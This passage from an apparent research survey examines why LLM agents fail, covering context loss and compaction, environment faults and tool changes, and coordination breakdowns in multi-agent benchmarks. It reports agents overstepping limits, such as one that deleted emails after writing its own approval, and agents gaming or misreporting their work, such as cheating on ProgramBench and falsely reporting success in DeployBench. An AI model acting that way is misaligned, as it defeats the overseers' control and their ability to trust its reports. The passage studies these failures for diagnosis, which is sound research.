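Few failures are labelled directly as context loss. Lost conversation history accounts for 2.8% of the failures labelled in MAST, and Tang and colleagues' judge attributed 4.30% of breakdowns in real coding sessions to context loss. In SWE-Interact, however, about a third of the labels were for requirements that the agent had received but never implemented.

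These figures are hard to reconcile, partly because information can go missing in several ways, and some of these are much easier to see in a trace than others. Suppose the clothing shop's agent again orders a green jacket for a customer who wanted a blue one.

| How the colour went missing | What the trace shows |
|---|---|
| Never retrieved | The order record names the colour, but the agent never opens it |
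| Cut off at the length limit | The customer named the colour early on, but the text sent to the model at the failing step begins later |
| Dropped in a summary | A summary replaces the early messages and doesn't mention the colour |
| Present but ignored | The text sent to the model includes the colour, and the agent orders green anyway |
| Displaced by irrelevant material | The agent takes the colour from an unrelated order in its context |
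| Erased at a restart | The service restarts, and the next request reaches the model without the earlier messages |

A fact that the agent never retrieved isn't strictly lost, but the result can look the same. An annotator can't tell from the conversation log whether a customer's message was cut from the model's input or was included and ignored, because the message appears in the log in both cases. Distinguishing the two requires the exact text that the harness sent to the model.

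Four of these cases would count as insufficient context in the *Diagnosing with Insights* taxonomy, because the model's input at the failing step doesn't contain the colour. The ignored colour would be a context miss, and the colour taken from an unrelated order would be wrong context. The distinction matters for repairs, because restoring missing information doesn't help an agent that ignored information it already had. An overlooked instruction could count as either a context miss or a failure to follow instructions, which is a separate category in the taxonomy. The paper's dataset can't show how common each type is, because the researchers inserted the errors into successful runs.

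### Missing facts and distracting ones

In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 traces by hand from three models that each attempted ten tasks 30 times. The tasks involved files, spreadsheets and databases.

Some agents failed because they didn't look up information they could have found with one tool call. DeepSeek V3.1 failed 10 of 30 runs on a task with four data files. In all ten, it previewed only a few lines of each file and then misjudged which values to search for. Asked about orders with the status "inactive", for example, it counted every order that was not "active". Granite 4 Small, a smaller model, often guessed the names of database tables and columns. It solved one database task in 13 of 30 runs, but in all 30 when the instructions told it to inspect the database's structure first.

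Roig's clearest evidence that irrelevant data misleads agents comes from a database with six tables, only three of which were needed to answer the question. DeepSeek failed 10 of 30 runs, always by multiplying the order amount by a base price from an irrelevant table, although the order amount was already the revenue. Granite failed 11 runs. In 4 of them it wrongly concluded that a necessary table was missing, and most of the other 7 contained the same multiplication error. Another annotator might reasonably classify that error as misreading a table. Roig also didn't run the same question without the extra tables, so the traces don't show how many more failures those tables caused. DeepSeek solved another task every time, even though three of the four files provided were irrelevant.

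Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, compared conversations with and without irrelevant material. In 4,416 trials, 12 models read a file of eight formatting rules and then investigated a simulated software fault. In one condition, they also received 20 irrelevant tool descriptions, totaling about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With these descriptions, the share of reports that met every requirement but broke a prohibition rose by about 13 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 7 for Llama 3.3 70B. Gamage had picked these two models for closer study because they were among the most affected.

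As conversations went on, compliance with prohibitions fell more than compliance with requirements. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. The rules were still in the context, because the conversations were far shorter than the models' context limits. Gemma 4 31B broke almost none of the rules. The rules concerned only formatting, and Gamage didn't test whether compliance with other bans, such as one on disclosing passwords, would fall in the same way.

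### Cut off, or left out of a summary

When the context window fills up, the harness can delete old messages or have a model replace them with a summary, which developers call compaction. Summaries tend to preserve the goal and the progress but may omit rules about how to do the work.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, placed one such rule at the start of histories of 100,000 tokens or more, then shortened the histories in several ways. Keeping only the last five turns preserved at most 0.4% of the rules. Across all methods, including summaries by language models, the average was 17%. Results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini, using a summary template with a heading for constraints, kept 98% of the rules in research tasks but 6.7% in long chats. The chats were artificial, each made by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, but losses were also heavy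 in real material. No method tested on 126 constraints that people had written in software issues kept more than 28.6% of them.

Coding agents in actual use seem to lose less. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 SWE-chat sessions in which the harness had compacted the conversation. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that developers had stated before compaction. The next summary omitted 19% of these constraints (24.5% according to a second judge model). It omitted only 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

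Losses accumulate when a harness compacts the context repeatedly, because each new summary builds on the last. Salle and colleagues also ran agents on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program without access to its source code. The opening message contains three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.9 and the thirtieth omitted 2.7. The summary prompt included a request for constraints that should persist, but Claude Opus 4.6 still omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

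These losses barely affected the agents' scores. Salle and colleagues varied how early the harness compacted the conversation and found no measurable effect on the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored about 0.60 on reproducing research papers with later compaction and 0.38 with the earliest. The researchers' explanation is that benchmark agents can recover most of what they need from their own files, whereas a user's rule may exist only in the conversation. If so, an agent can lose a rule, break it and still pass, and researchers who label only failed runs will miss the violation.

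### Erased when a service restarts

Companies often run agents in containers, which are packaged programs that a platform can stop and replace at any time. Restarting a container clears the program's working memory but keeps its files, while replacing the container, for instance during an update, deletes the files too. An agent that must remember a conversation therefore needs storage outside the container.

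*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined the code and deployment files of 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph, a popular framework. Of the 265 that needed to keep information between requests, 99 (37.4%) would lose it at a restart and 110 (41.5%) would lose it when the platform replaced the container. Most of the 99 had no permanent storage. Others had a database but didn't save the agent's conversations in it. Of 56 systems that paused for a person's approval, 23 would lose the paused task at a restart.

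The researchers then tested 12 systems by restarting, replacing or stopping their containers. They had predicted 16 failures of various kinds from the code, and 14 occurred. To test memory, they held a conversation, restarted or replaced the container, asked a question that depended on the earlier messages, and checked whether those messages still reached the model. Replacing the container erased the conversation in three of the four systems where they expected it to. The fourth kept the conversation because its prebuilt image saved it in a way that wasn't visible in the project's own files.

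These percentages show what share of systems are at risk, but nobody has measured how often a restart interrupts a real task. Failure datasets don't provide that number either, because benchmark runs normally finish without a planned restart, and some researchers discard runs with infrastructure errors before labelling.

### Why so few failures carry the label

Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent at the start to ask before exchanging anything, and fifty turns later the agent makes an exchange without asking. The log clearly shows both the instruction and the violation, but if the harness removed the instruction from the agent's context in between, the log may not show that removal. An annotator using Tang and colleagues' codebook would naturally label this an "instruction-following failure", which doesn't identify why the agent broke the instruction.

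That label covers 36.49% of their episodes. If one in ten of those was really a case of lost context, the share for context loss would rise from 4.30% to about 8%. The episodes with no identified cause may include more such cases. The rules that summaries omit most often, about how to work and what to leave alone, are also the kind that developers often complained about. This overlap is suggestive, but Salle and colleagues looked only at sessions with compaction and didn't check whether the agent later broke the missing rules.

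The 4.30% is therefore probably too low, but memory loss doesn't explain every late violation. In Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, cheating began before the first summary, when the rules were still in the context. An agent that is already cheating may also have little reason to repeat the rule in its summary, so the violation could cause the omission. Labels can also overcount forgetting, because a judge who calls an unimplemented requirement "forgotten" usually can't tell whether the agent forgot it, skipped it or ran out of steps.

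### Restating the rule

Counterfactual replay could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would restore the run to the moment before the unauthorised exchange and check whether the model's input still contained the customer's rule. They would then let the agent continue several times with nothing changed, several times with the rule restated, and several times with a placebo, an unrelated reminder of the same length. In a separate copy of the run, they would ask the agent which rules applied.

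If the rule was missing from the agent's input and only restating it prevented the exchange, losing the rule caused the failure. If the rule was still in the input and the agent could recite it, but obeyed it only after a reminder, the agent had the information but wasn't using it. If the agent made the exchange right after being reminded of the rule, lost context is a poor explanation.

Several teams have run parts of this experiment. In *Governance Decay* (2026), models never broke a policy that was visible in the full context, but they broke it in 30% of runs after one compaction. To isolate the cause, the researchers gave a GLM model a summary without the policy, and it broke the policy 60% of the time. When they put the policy back into the same summary, the violations stopped. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) shows what this looks like in a trace. An operator told an agent to plan the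 reversal of a software release but not to carry it out. Two runs used different versions of that instruction but began with the same two steps, in which the agent inspected the release and a trial reversal failed. The runs diverged at the third step, once the instruction was gone from one of them.

Wang and colleagues found that reminding an agent of a rule doesn't always make it comply. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. It deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. They then resumed from 20 saved points, five times each, with messages such as "Keep going." The agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the rule. When the first new message restated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations.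 In one case it wrote the approval itself and then acted on it. The summaries therefore probably didn't cause all 30 of the earlier violations.

The same team tested the model on six rules in long histories of agents using tools. It could respond freely or call a tool.

| What the model received | Share of responses that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history, without the rule | 27.8% |
| Full history, with the rule at the start | 73.4% |
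| Summary of the history that contained the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary, followed by the rule | 99.7% |

After compaction, the model followed the rule barely more often than when it had never been given the rule. Even with the rule in the full history, it broke it in about a quarter of responses. The 99.7% result with the reminder suggests that the model could have obeyed in nearly all of these cases, but the text in that condition was also much shorter, so the reminder may not explain the whole difference.

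*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) comes closest to the full experiment for rules that stay in the context. Zhu and Yuan gave seven models one lasting rule, continued the conversation for up to 12 turns, and then made a request that the rule applied to. The models failed in 79 of 875 attempts. For each failure, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model to state the rule, which it could do in 70 cases (88.6%). Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures, but without it the share was still 84.4%.

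Zhu and Yuan then restated the rule, which fully repaired 53% of Gemini's failures and 67% to 100% of the other models', or about 49 of the 79 in total. So in most of the 79 cases, the model could recite the rule and follow it, but didn't follow it until reminded. Some of the remaining failures probably had nothing to do with memory. In longer, 50-turn conversations, the models could always recite rules involving numbers but followed them only 79% of the time, and every failure involved counting something within the answer. The researchers also counted a response as a failure if it obeyed the rule but didn't properly answer the request, so the 79 may include a few cases where the model broke no rule.

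Reminders can work even when they are part of the original prompt. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) examined instructions that apply only at the end of an answer, such as closing with a certain phrase. It found that making the instruction more prominent improved compliance by 13 to 21% when the prompt contained a long text.

Estimates of how common context loss is depend heavily on whether they count cases where an agent can recite a rule but doesn't apply it. Most of Zhu and Yuan's failures count only if the definition includes information that is still in the model's input but that the agent no longer uses. Under that definition, many violations that annotators now label as disobedience might count too. Researchers would have to run the experiment on failures from real sessions to find out how many, and nobody has yet done so.

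## How often does a changed or broken environment cause the failure?

Suppose the clothing shop's agent tells a customer that the large blue jacket is out of stock, although there are six in the warehouse. The search tool may have timed out, which is an environment fault. The shop may have renamed the colour from "blue" to "navy" overnight, which is an environment change. Or the tool may have worked as designed and returned the first ten of 34 jackets, and the agent never asked for the next page. This last case is poor exploration, where the environment works but the agent fails to find or understand what it offers.

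Someone with access to the shop's systems could often tell these three cases apart by rerunning the agent's search. If the fault was brief, the search now works. If the environment changed, the search still fails, although it worked the month before. If the agent explored poorly, the search returns the same ten jackets, and the blue one is on the next page. Researchers who label finished traces can rarely run such tests, and few labelling schemes distinguish all three.

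In the benchmark runs that Barke and colleagues labelled, system failures were rare except in Flash, which works on live cloud services. They made up 14.3% of Flash's critical failures. Bug reports suggest that the environment plays a much larger role.

### Outside causes in papers and bug reports

Li and colleagues compared 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 described in public bug reports and proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They sorted the failures into 65 types, one of which covers failures of an external tool or API (an interface through which one program calls another).

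| Type of failure | Papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| External API or tool failure | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Tool misuse by the agent | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Badly formatted input | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Misinterpretation of what the agent perceived | 8.6% | 1.0% |

They also judged the agent mainly responsible in 51.7% of the GitHub records, something outside the agent in 47.5%, and a mixture in 0.8%. A second annotator independently labelled 150 of these records, and agreement on responsibility had a kappa of 0.71.

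Li and colleagues warn that the comparison shows which failures each source makes visible, not how common those failures are. The 47.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often the environment makes agents fail. The sources still differed in where failures occurred when the researchers gave each code repository equal weight or left out the ten largest. A few unusual projects therefore don't explain the difference, but these checks can't reveal failures that nobody reported.

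It also covers more than the environment, since causes outside the agent include badly formatted input and a model's inability to generalise beyond its training. For 6.4% of the GitHub records, the evidence showed only that the cause lay outside the agent. The 26.3% for external APIs and tools is closer to a measure of how often the environment causes failure, but the label covers both APIs that have changed and APIs that are unavailable, so even this large collection doesn't show how often each is the cause.

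Many of these failures would be hard to record under older taxonomies. Li and colleagues count 63% of the GitHub episodes as types with no counterpart in MAST. They checked 50 episodes individually and judged that 39 did not fit MAST's categories. MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents work together, but researchers who use it will record few environment failures, however many occur.

Whether a failure's cause lies in the agent or outside it does seem to matter for repairs. Li and colleagues examined 50 episodes and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of those failures had outside causes, and developers fixed all ten outside the agent. Of the seven agent failures, they fixed four in the agent itself and three through configuration, the framework or documentation.

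Public bug reports miss failures that produce no error message. The operator of one personal assistant, which has run continuously since March 2026 and has about 40 scheduled jobs, investigated 22 such incidents over eight weeks. The largest class, with eight incidents, was operational steps that nobody had carried out or whose failure the diagnostic tools had missed. The other four classes were platform quirks, mistaken design assumptions, suppressed error messages, and fabrication by the model.

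In one incident, a malformed character made a request fail, and the error messages ended up among the notes a model was supposed to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the assistant sent it to the user. Someone who read only that message would label the failure as invented information, but it began with bad input and a logging mistake. This case can't show how often technical faults lead to apparent model errors, because it comes from one system, whose operator classified the incidents with an AI model's help and without independent annotators. The classified incidents also leave out any failures that nobody had noticed yet.

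### When the environment works but the agent can't find its way

*Aegis* examined 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, three OpenAI models from 2025. The agents changed flight bookings, handled shop orders, managed files, analysed customer-service data and worked with medical records. Exploration failures, in which the agent did not gather the information it needed, made up 30% of failures for GPT-4.1, 27% for GPT-4.1 mini and 29% for o3.

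In the medical tasks, the tool for retrieving a patient's records returned only some of them by default. Agents often didn't realise this and worked from an incomplete history. Of GPT-4.1's 16 exploration failures, 10 came from the medical tasks and none from the shop or customer-service tasks. The overall share of about 30% therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks the researchers chose.

They then changed the environments but kept the model, prompts and tasks the same. The medical tool now showed how many records existed and how many the agent had seen. The command for changing folders confirmed the new location and listed its contents. A product search also returned the products sorted by price, and the booking tool rejected changes that the airline's rules did not allow. If agents nearly always followed one call with a particular second call, the first call now returned both results.

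These changes raised success rates by 6.7% to 12.5% on average, depending on the benchmark. The gain was larger on the tasks whose failures the researchers had studied (11.8%) than on new tasks (7.0%). The total counts for GPT-4.1 across the 150 studied tasks show which failures the changes prevented.

| First failure in the run | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Poor exploration | 16 | 3 |
| Error in processing a tool's output | 14 | 6 |
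| Ran out of turns or text allowance | 12 | 8 |
| Did not follow the user's instruction | 7 | 11 |
| Broke a rule, or wrongly refused a valid action | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 53 | 32 |

Fixing one problem sometimes exposed another. After the change to the medical tool, no run failed because the agent explored poorly, but in four runs the agent gathered so much data that it exceeded its limits. Failures to follow the user's instructions increased overall, probably because some agents now got far enough to make that mistake.

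Many of the 21 runs whose failures disappeared had more than one root cause, so the environment was not necessarily the only thing to blame. The medical agent would have succeeded either if it had requested the remaining records or if the tool's output had shown that there were more. A better model can also help with this kind of problem. Losing track of the current folder accounted for 23% of GPT-4.1's failures in the file tasks but only 10% of o3's.

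The case for blaming the environment is strongest when a tool hides something any user would need to know, such as the fact that its list is incomplete. It is weaker when the improved tool does the agent's work, for example by sorting products or calculating an average. The models could do these calculations when they received only the relevant numbers, so the surrounding text seems to have distracted them. In such cases the experiment shows that changing the tool is an effective fix, but not that the original tool was defective.

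Telling an agent more about its environment doesn't always work either. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions by operating live websites through screenshots. In ten tasks where the agent kept repeating a useless action, Han added messages saying the action had not changed the page. The agent acknowledged these messages in its reasoning but still repeated the action, and solved none of the ten tasks.

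Many of this agent's other failures came from the harness. The service that ran the model shrank each screenshot before the model saw it, but the harness applied the model's coordinates to the full-size image. Every click landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges. To someone reading the trace, the agent seemed to click on empty space because it had misread the page. The version that corrected the coordinates solved 20 of 24 tasks, up from 8, although it also included other changes.

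Han entered four submissions in a competition, all using Claude Opus 4.6. Changes to the harness raised the score from 31 out of 100 in the first to 57 in the last. Each score comes from a single run, and live websites vary from run to run, but a 26-point rise is hard to explain by chance alone. The websites worked throughout, but the code that carried out the agent's clicks contained a mistake. Labelling the resulting failures as, say, "misread page" would have wrongly attributed them to the agent's reasoning.

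### Old software on a new machine

Software can stop working even if nobody edits it, because the compilers and libraries around it change. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can cope with this. They gave five models a fresh machine and the code behind a published research paper, and asked them to get the software running. A hidden test then tried to run a short version of an experiment from the paper. The 51 tasks cover research from 2008 to 2025. All of them were possible, since the researchers' own set-up scripts passed every test.

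The agents failed in 181 of 255 runs. The best evidence on whether changes in the environment caused failures comes from ten pieces of software that were released between 2011 and 2018 and have not been updated since 2020. Five of these ten needed repairs to work with modern tools, compared with 3 of the other 41. Agents succeeded in 10 of 50 runs (20%) on the ten and 64 of 205 (31%) on the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to compatibility problems. This is plausible, but half of the ten needed no such repair, and with so few tasks the gap could partly reflect other differences in difficulty.

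One of the ten, a data-storage system called SILT, no longer compiled because a library had removed features it relied on. GPT-5.3-Codex got the software running by writing a 52-line replacement and editing eight other files. GPT-5.4 Mini made the simpler corrections, couldn't solve the rest, and stopped with an honest report of partial success. An annotator could attribute GPT-5.4 Mini's failure to the changed library or to the agent's limited skill. GPT-5.3-Codex's success shows that an agent could overcome the change, but not that every agent should be expected to.

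An LLM-based diagnostic agent examined the failed runs and found five recurring problems:

- missing or incompatible packages
- incorrect set-up of graphics processors
- failed compilation
- missing or misplaced files and outputs
- trouble with virtual machines and services

In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent itself decided that it had finished or could go no further, even though nearly all the failures look environmental when judged by this list. In 60 of those 102 runs, the agent reported success. One agent stopped after testing its installation on a toy example, but it had never installed another package that the paper's experiment needed.

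Such a run can correctly count as either a missing package or an inadequate check. The choice matters because an automatic search for crashes, missing packages and compilation errors caught only 45.3% of the failures. In the rest, the software seemed to run but did not produce what the experiment required. Because the task was to build a working environment, a missing package often means the agent did not finish the work. DeployBench therefore provides little evidence about how often a package goes missing for an agent that starts with everything in place.

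### How often do tools and websites really change?

Plenty of evidence shows that tools and websites change, but very little of it distinguishes changes from faults, and none of it establishes what share of failed runs each causes. The best data on tools cover servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. Each server offers a set of tools, which its developer can revise at any time.

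*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured changes and faults separately. In the 515 servers whose published versions it traced, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%. In weekly tests of remotely hosted servers over three months, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

These figures don't translate directly into agent failures, because many modifications only reword a tool's description and some of the servers that stopped working may have had few users. The two measures also overlap, since Liu and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to updates that caused compatibility problems. A developer's change can therefore look to the agent like an ordinary outage.

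To test how agents respond to change, the researchers had a language model revise 123 servers in ways that resembled real updates. Performance on the same tasks fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The traces contained 34.1% more planning errors and 35.6% more reasoning errors after the revisions. Someone who saw only the runs with the revised tools would probably have blamed the agent, because those traces don't show that the tools had changed.

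Sometimes a change doesn't cause an error message. The 2026 paper *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* describes two versions of the MCP server for GitHub. If a request to create a code repository doesn't specify whether the repository should be private, version 1.3 makes it public and version 1.4 makes it private. An agent built for the newer version could therefore publish confidential code if it ran with the older one, and the call would appear in the trace as a success.

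Nobody knows how common such silent changes are. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive server versions in an MCP registry, but the registry keeps no version history of the tools' definitions, so the comparison couldn't detect changes in what a tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) called real tools and repeated the calls a day later. Of 59 tools, 4 behaved differently, but 3 of those belonged to a weather server, whose answers should change. One day is also too short to estimate how many tools change over a year.

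For websites, most of the evidence comes from researchers who maintain benchmarks. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. That figure includes both tasks that nobody can complete any more and tasks that may still be possible by another route, so it doesn't measure how often a redesign would make an agent fail.

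Researchers usually remove such tasks before testing, so their results leave out many environment failures. *Back to Basics* (2026) reduced the WebVoyager benchmark from 643 tasks to 536, partly by dropping 48 impossible tasks and 16 with outdated wording. It also reduced another benchmark from 300 tasks to 280 by excluding nine websites that blocked the researchers' network. A task may be impossible because the site has changed, as with the outdated wording, or because the agent can't access it, as with the blocked sites.

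Researchers can also disagree about which tasks are impossible. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), one team excluded 55 WebVoyager tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Another team made tasks easier, for example by accepting a recipe rated 4.5 stars where the original required five. If researchers remove hard tasks as well as broken ones, they underestimate the failures caused by the agent as well as those caused by the environment.

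Han provides a rare breakdown that partly separates environment problems from the agent's own errors. The agent answered about 55 of 100 live-website tasks correctly in at least one local run. Another 16 tasks involved sites that Han's network couldn't reach. In 13, the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition from the website's. Six ran into obstacles such as CAPTCHAs or answers spread over several pages, and only about seven failed because of the agent's own errors or limitations. The categories overlap slightly, and counting each task's best result leaves out mistakes that the agent avoided in another run.

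Even these cases are hard to classify. A site that is unreachable from one network may be down or may be blocking visitors. The 13 mismatched answers include both new data and disagreements about what to measure, such as whether to calculate a gas's warming effect over 20 or 100 years. In these tasks, the agent may have read the website correctly and still failed because the test's expected answer no longer matched the site.

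In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) isolated the effect of redesign by building six versions of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, in styles from different periods of the web. The tasks and data stayed the same, and all the sites were meant to be working. Agents that relied on images were the most sensitive to the redesigns. The open model Qwen-3 VL 8B succeeded in 2.6% to 21.4% of tasks, depending on the version, when it worked from screenshots with labels on the clickable elements. When it read the page's code instead, it succeeded in 20.4% to 27.8%.

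This comparison mainly shows that some designs are harder to use, since the agent hadn't been built for any particular version. Another experiment comes closer to what happens when a familiar site changes. Ishmam and Marino trained a model, Qwen-3 4B, on successful runs from the oldest version. The training barely raised its success rate on that version, from 22.0% to 23.0%, and lowered its success rate on a modern version from 18.8% to 9.7%. The models tested were small and failed most tasks on every version, so stronger agents may cope better with a redesign.

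## How often does coordination between agents break down?

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents building a command-line tool for transferring files. The reviewing agent asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The testing agent could read this request, but it wrote tests for an unrelated square function, and the next review accepted those tests as correct.

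Coordination clearly broke down in that run, but other cases are harder to classify. In the data from one widely cited study, coordination problems account for less than 3% of recorded failures under one definition and nearly 80% under another.

### The MAST dataset

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applied the 14 failure modes of MAST to 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems. The systems wrote programs, solved mathematics problems and answered general questions. Two of them, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and manager. The systems ran on several models from the GPT-4 family, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the shares reported for each failure mode may not hold for current agents.

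| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a step | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Reasoning that does not match action | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
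| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The 32.3% is a share of all labels across the 14 modes, so it doesn't mean that misalignment occurred in a third of failed runs.

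The same paper prints two other sets of shares. In a figure based on 210 traces, system design accounts for 41.8% of labels, misalignment for 36.9% and verification for 21.3%. Another figure gives 37.17%, 31.41% and 31.41%. Later papers may quote any of these sets. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, quotes the 210-trace version. The share for misalignment is similar in all three sets, but verification varies from about a fifth to almost a third.

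The labels are less certain than the agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.88) suggests, because an LLM judge labelled most of the traces, and its agreement with human labels was lower (a kappa of 0.77). Liu and colleagues had newer models relabel 851 of the traces and compared the results with the original labels, using a score that averages over the 14 modes and equals 1 for a perfect match. A small GPT model scored 0.13 with the original judging method, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.36. The best score, 0.40, came from GPT-5.4 when it was also told how the agents were connected. Errors in either set of labels could explain the low scores. The average also gives rare modes as much weight as common ones, so the low scores don't mean that the category totals are far off. But the shares of the rarest modes, including the two that most clearly concern coordination, are probably unreliable.

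### Which failures need a second agent?

The most common failure mode in the misalignment category is reasoning that does not match action, as when an agent describes a correct plan and then runs an unrelated command. An agent working alone can fail this way, and it can also drift off its task, restart a conversation or fail to ask the user a question. Only two modes in the category always require a second agent: withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Together they make up 2.75% of the labels.

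*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark in which an agent investigates faults in IT systems. The same type of agent ran on three different models. Its actions did not match its reasoning in 94% of traces with GPT-OSS-120B, 31% of traces with Gemini-3-Flash, and 92% of failed runs with Kimi-K2. MAST classes this mismatch as inter-agent misalignment, even though each agent worked alone.

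Counting only the two modes that always need a second agent is arguably too strict, because coordination includes agents checking one another's work. When a reviewer approves useless tests, as in the file-transfer example, the team has failed to coordinate, but the mistake counts as a verification failure in MAST. Disobeying an assigned role is also mainly a problem for teams.

| What counts as a coordination breakdown | Share of MAST labels |
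|---|---|
| Withheld information and ignored input | 3% |
| The above, plus disobeyed roles and missing or incorrect verification | 22% |
| The whole misalignment category | 32% |
| Misalignment and system design together | 77% |

The 22% figure is probably closest to what most people mean by a coordination breakdown. It is too high if some of the agents were checking their own work, and too low if some should have asked another agent for clarification. The published shares don't separate these cases.

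The broadest definition has been influential. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites MAST for the claim that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination problems rather than the limits of the underlying model. The 79% matches the sum of the first two categories in the 210-trace figure. But MAST has no category for model limits, so a weak model's failure goes under system design if the model ignores its instructions and under misalignment if it acts against its own plan. The labels therefore can't show that a better model would have made the same mistakes. The paper also describes MAST's failure rates as rates in production, although the traces come from benchmarks.

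The share for withheld information may be low partly because the agents that Cemri and colleagues studied shared an orchestrator and a workspace, so one agent could often see what another was doing. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their own private context and may act for different people. Its taxonomy has no equivalent of three MAST modes (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations). MAST lacks categories for some of the failures that the paper lists, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability, and for most of the failures that Li and colleagues found on GitHub.

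### Common labels and harmful ones

A failure label can be common without explaining why runs fail. Repeating a step is the most common failure mode in MAST, but on ITBench it also appeared in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. An agent investigating an outage, like an engineer, may check the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which compares the same three models on IT incidents, found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones.

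Incorrect verification separated the two groups much better.

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Sebin and colleagues sensibly recommend an external check, such as requiring an alert to clear before the agent can finish. However, the gap overstates how much incorrect verification contributes to failure. An agent that accepts its own wrong diagnosis has verified incorrectly almost by definition, whereas an agent with a correct diagnosis has less to get wrong at that stage. A better check might lead the first agent to try again, but would not necessarily help it find the right answer.

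Failed runs averaged 2.6 different failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. If researchers pooled these labels as in the MAST totals, a failed GPT-OSS-120B run would count, on average, about twice as much as a failed Gemini-3-Flash run. Some modes also occurred mostly with one model. For example, GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24% of traces, Kimi-K2 in 7% and Gemini-3-Flash in none.

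### When discussion doesn't correct an error

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* studies a different kind of team, in which three to seven agents debate a question. Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran 7,300 debates on finance, medicine, ethics, programming and other subjects, using open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. In most settings, the agents first answered independently, then read one another's answers and explanations and could revise their own, for up to five rounds. The researchers analysed 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

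Language models built most of the taxonomy and assigned the labels, which closely matched human labels on a sample of 200 debates. The taxonomy has six broad categories and 26 specific labels, and a debate can have several labels. To see which problems distinguish failed debates, the researchers also labelled 500 successful ones and compared them with failed debates on the same six datasets.

| Category | All 3,211 failed debates | Successful debates in the comparison | Failed debates in the comparison |
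|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery or correction | 94.9% | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus or decision | 83.4% | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination or orchestration | 53.0% | 14% | 53% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 44.5% | 39% | 38% |
| Reasoning or understanding the task | 43.3% | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | 14.2% | 35% | 18% |

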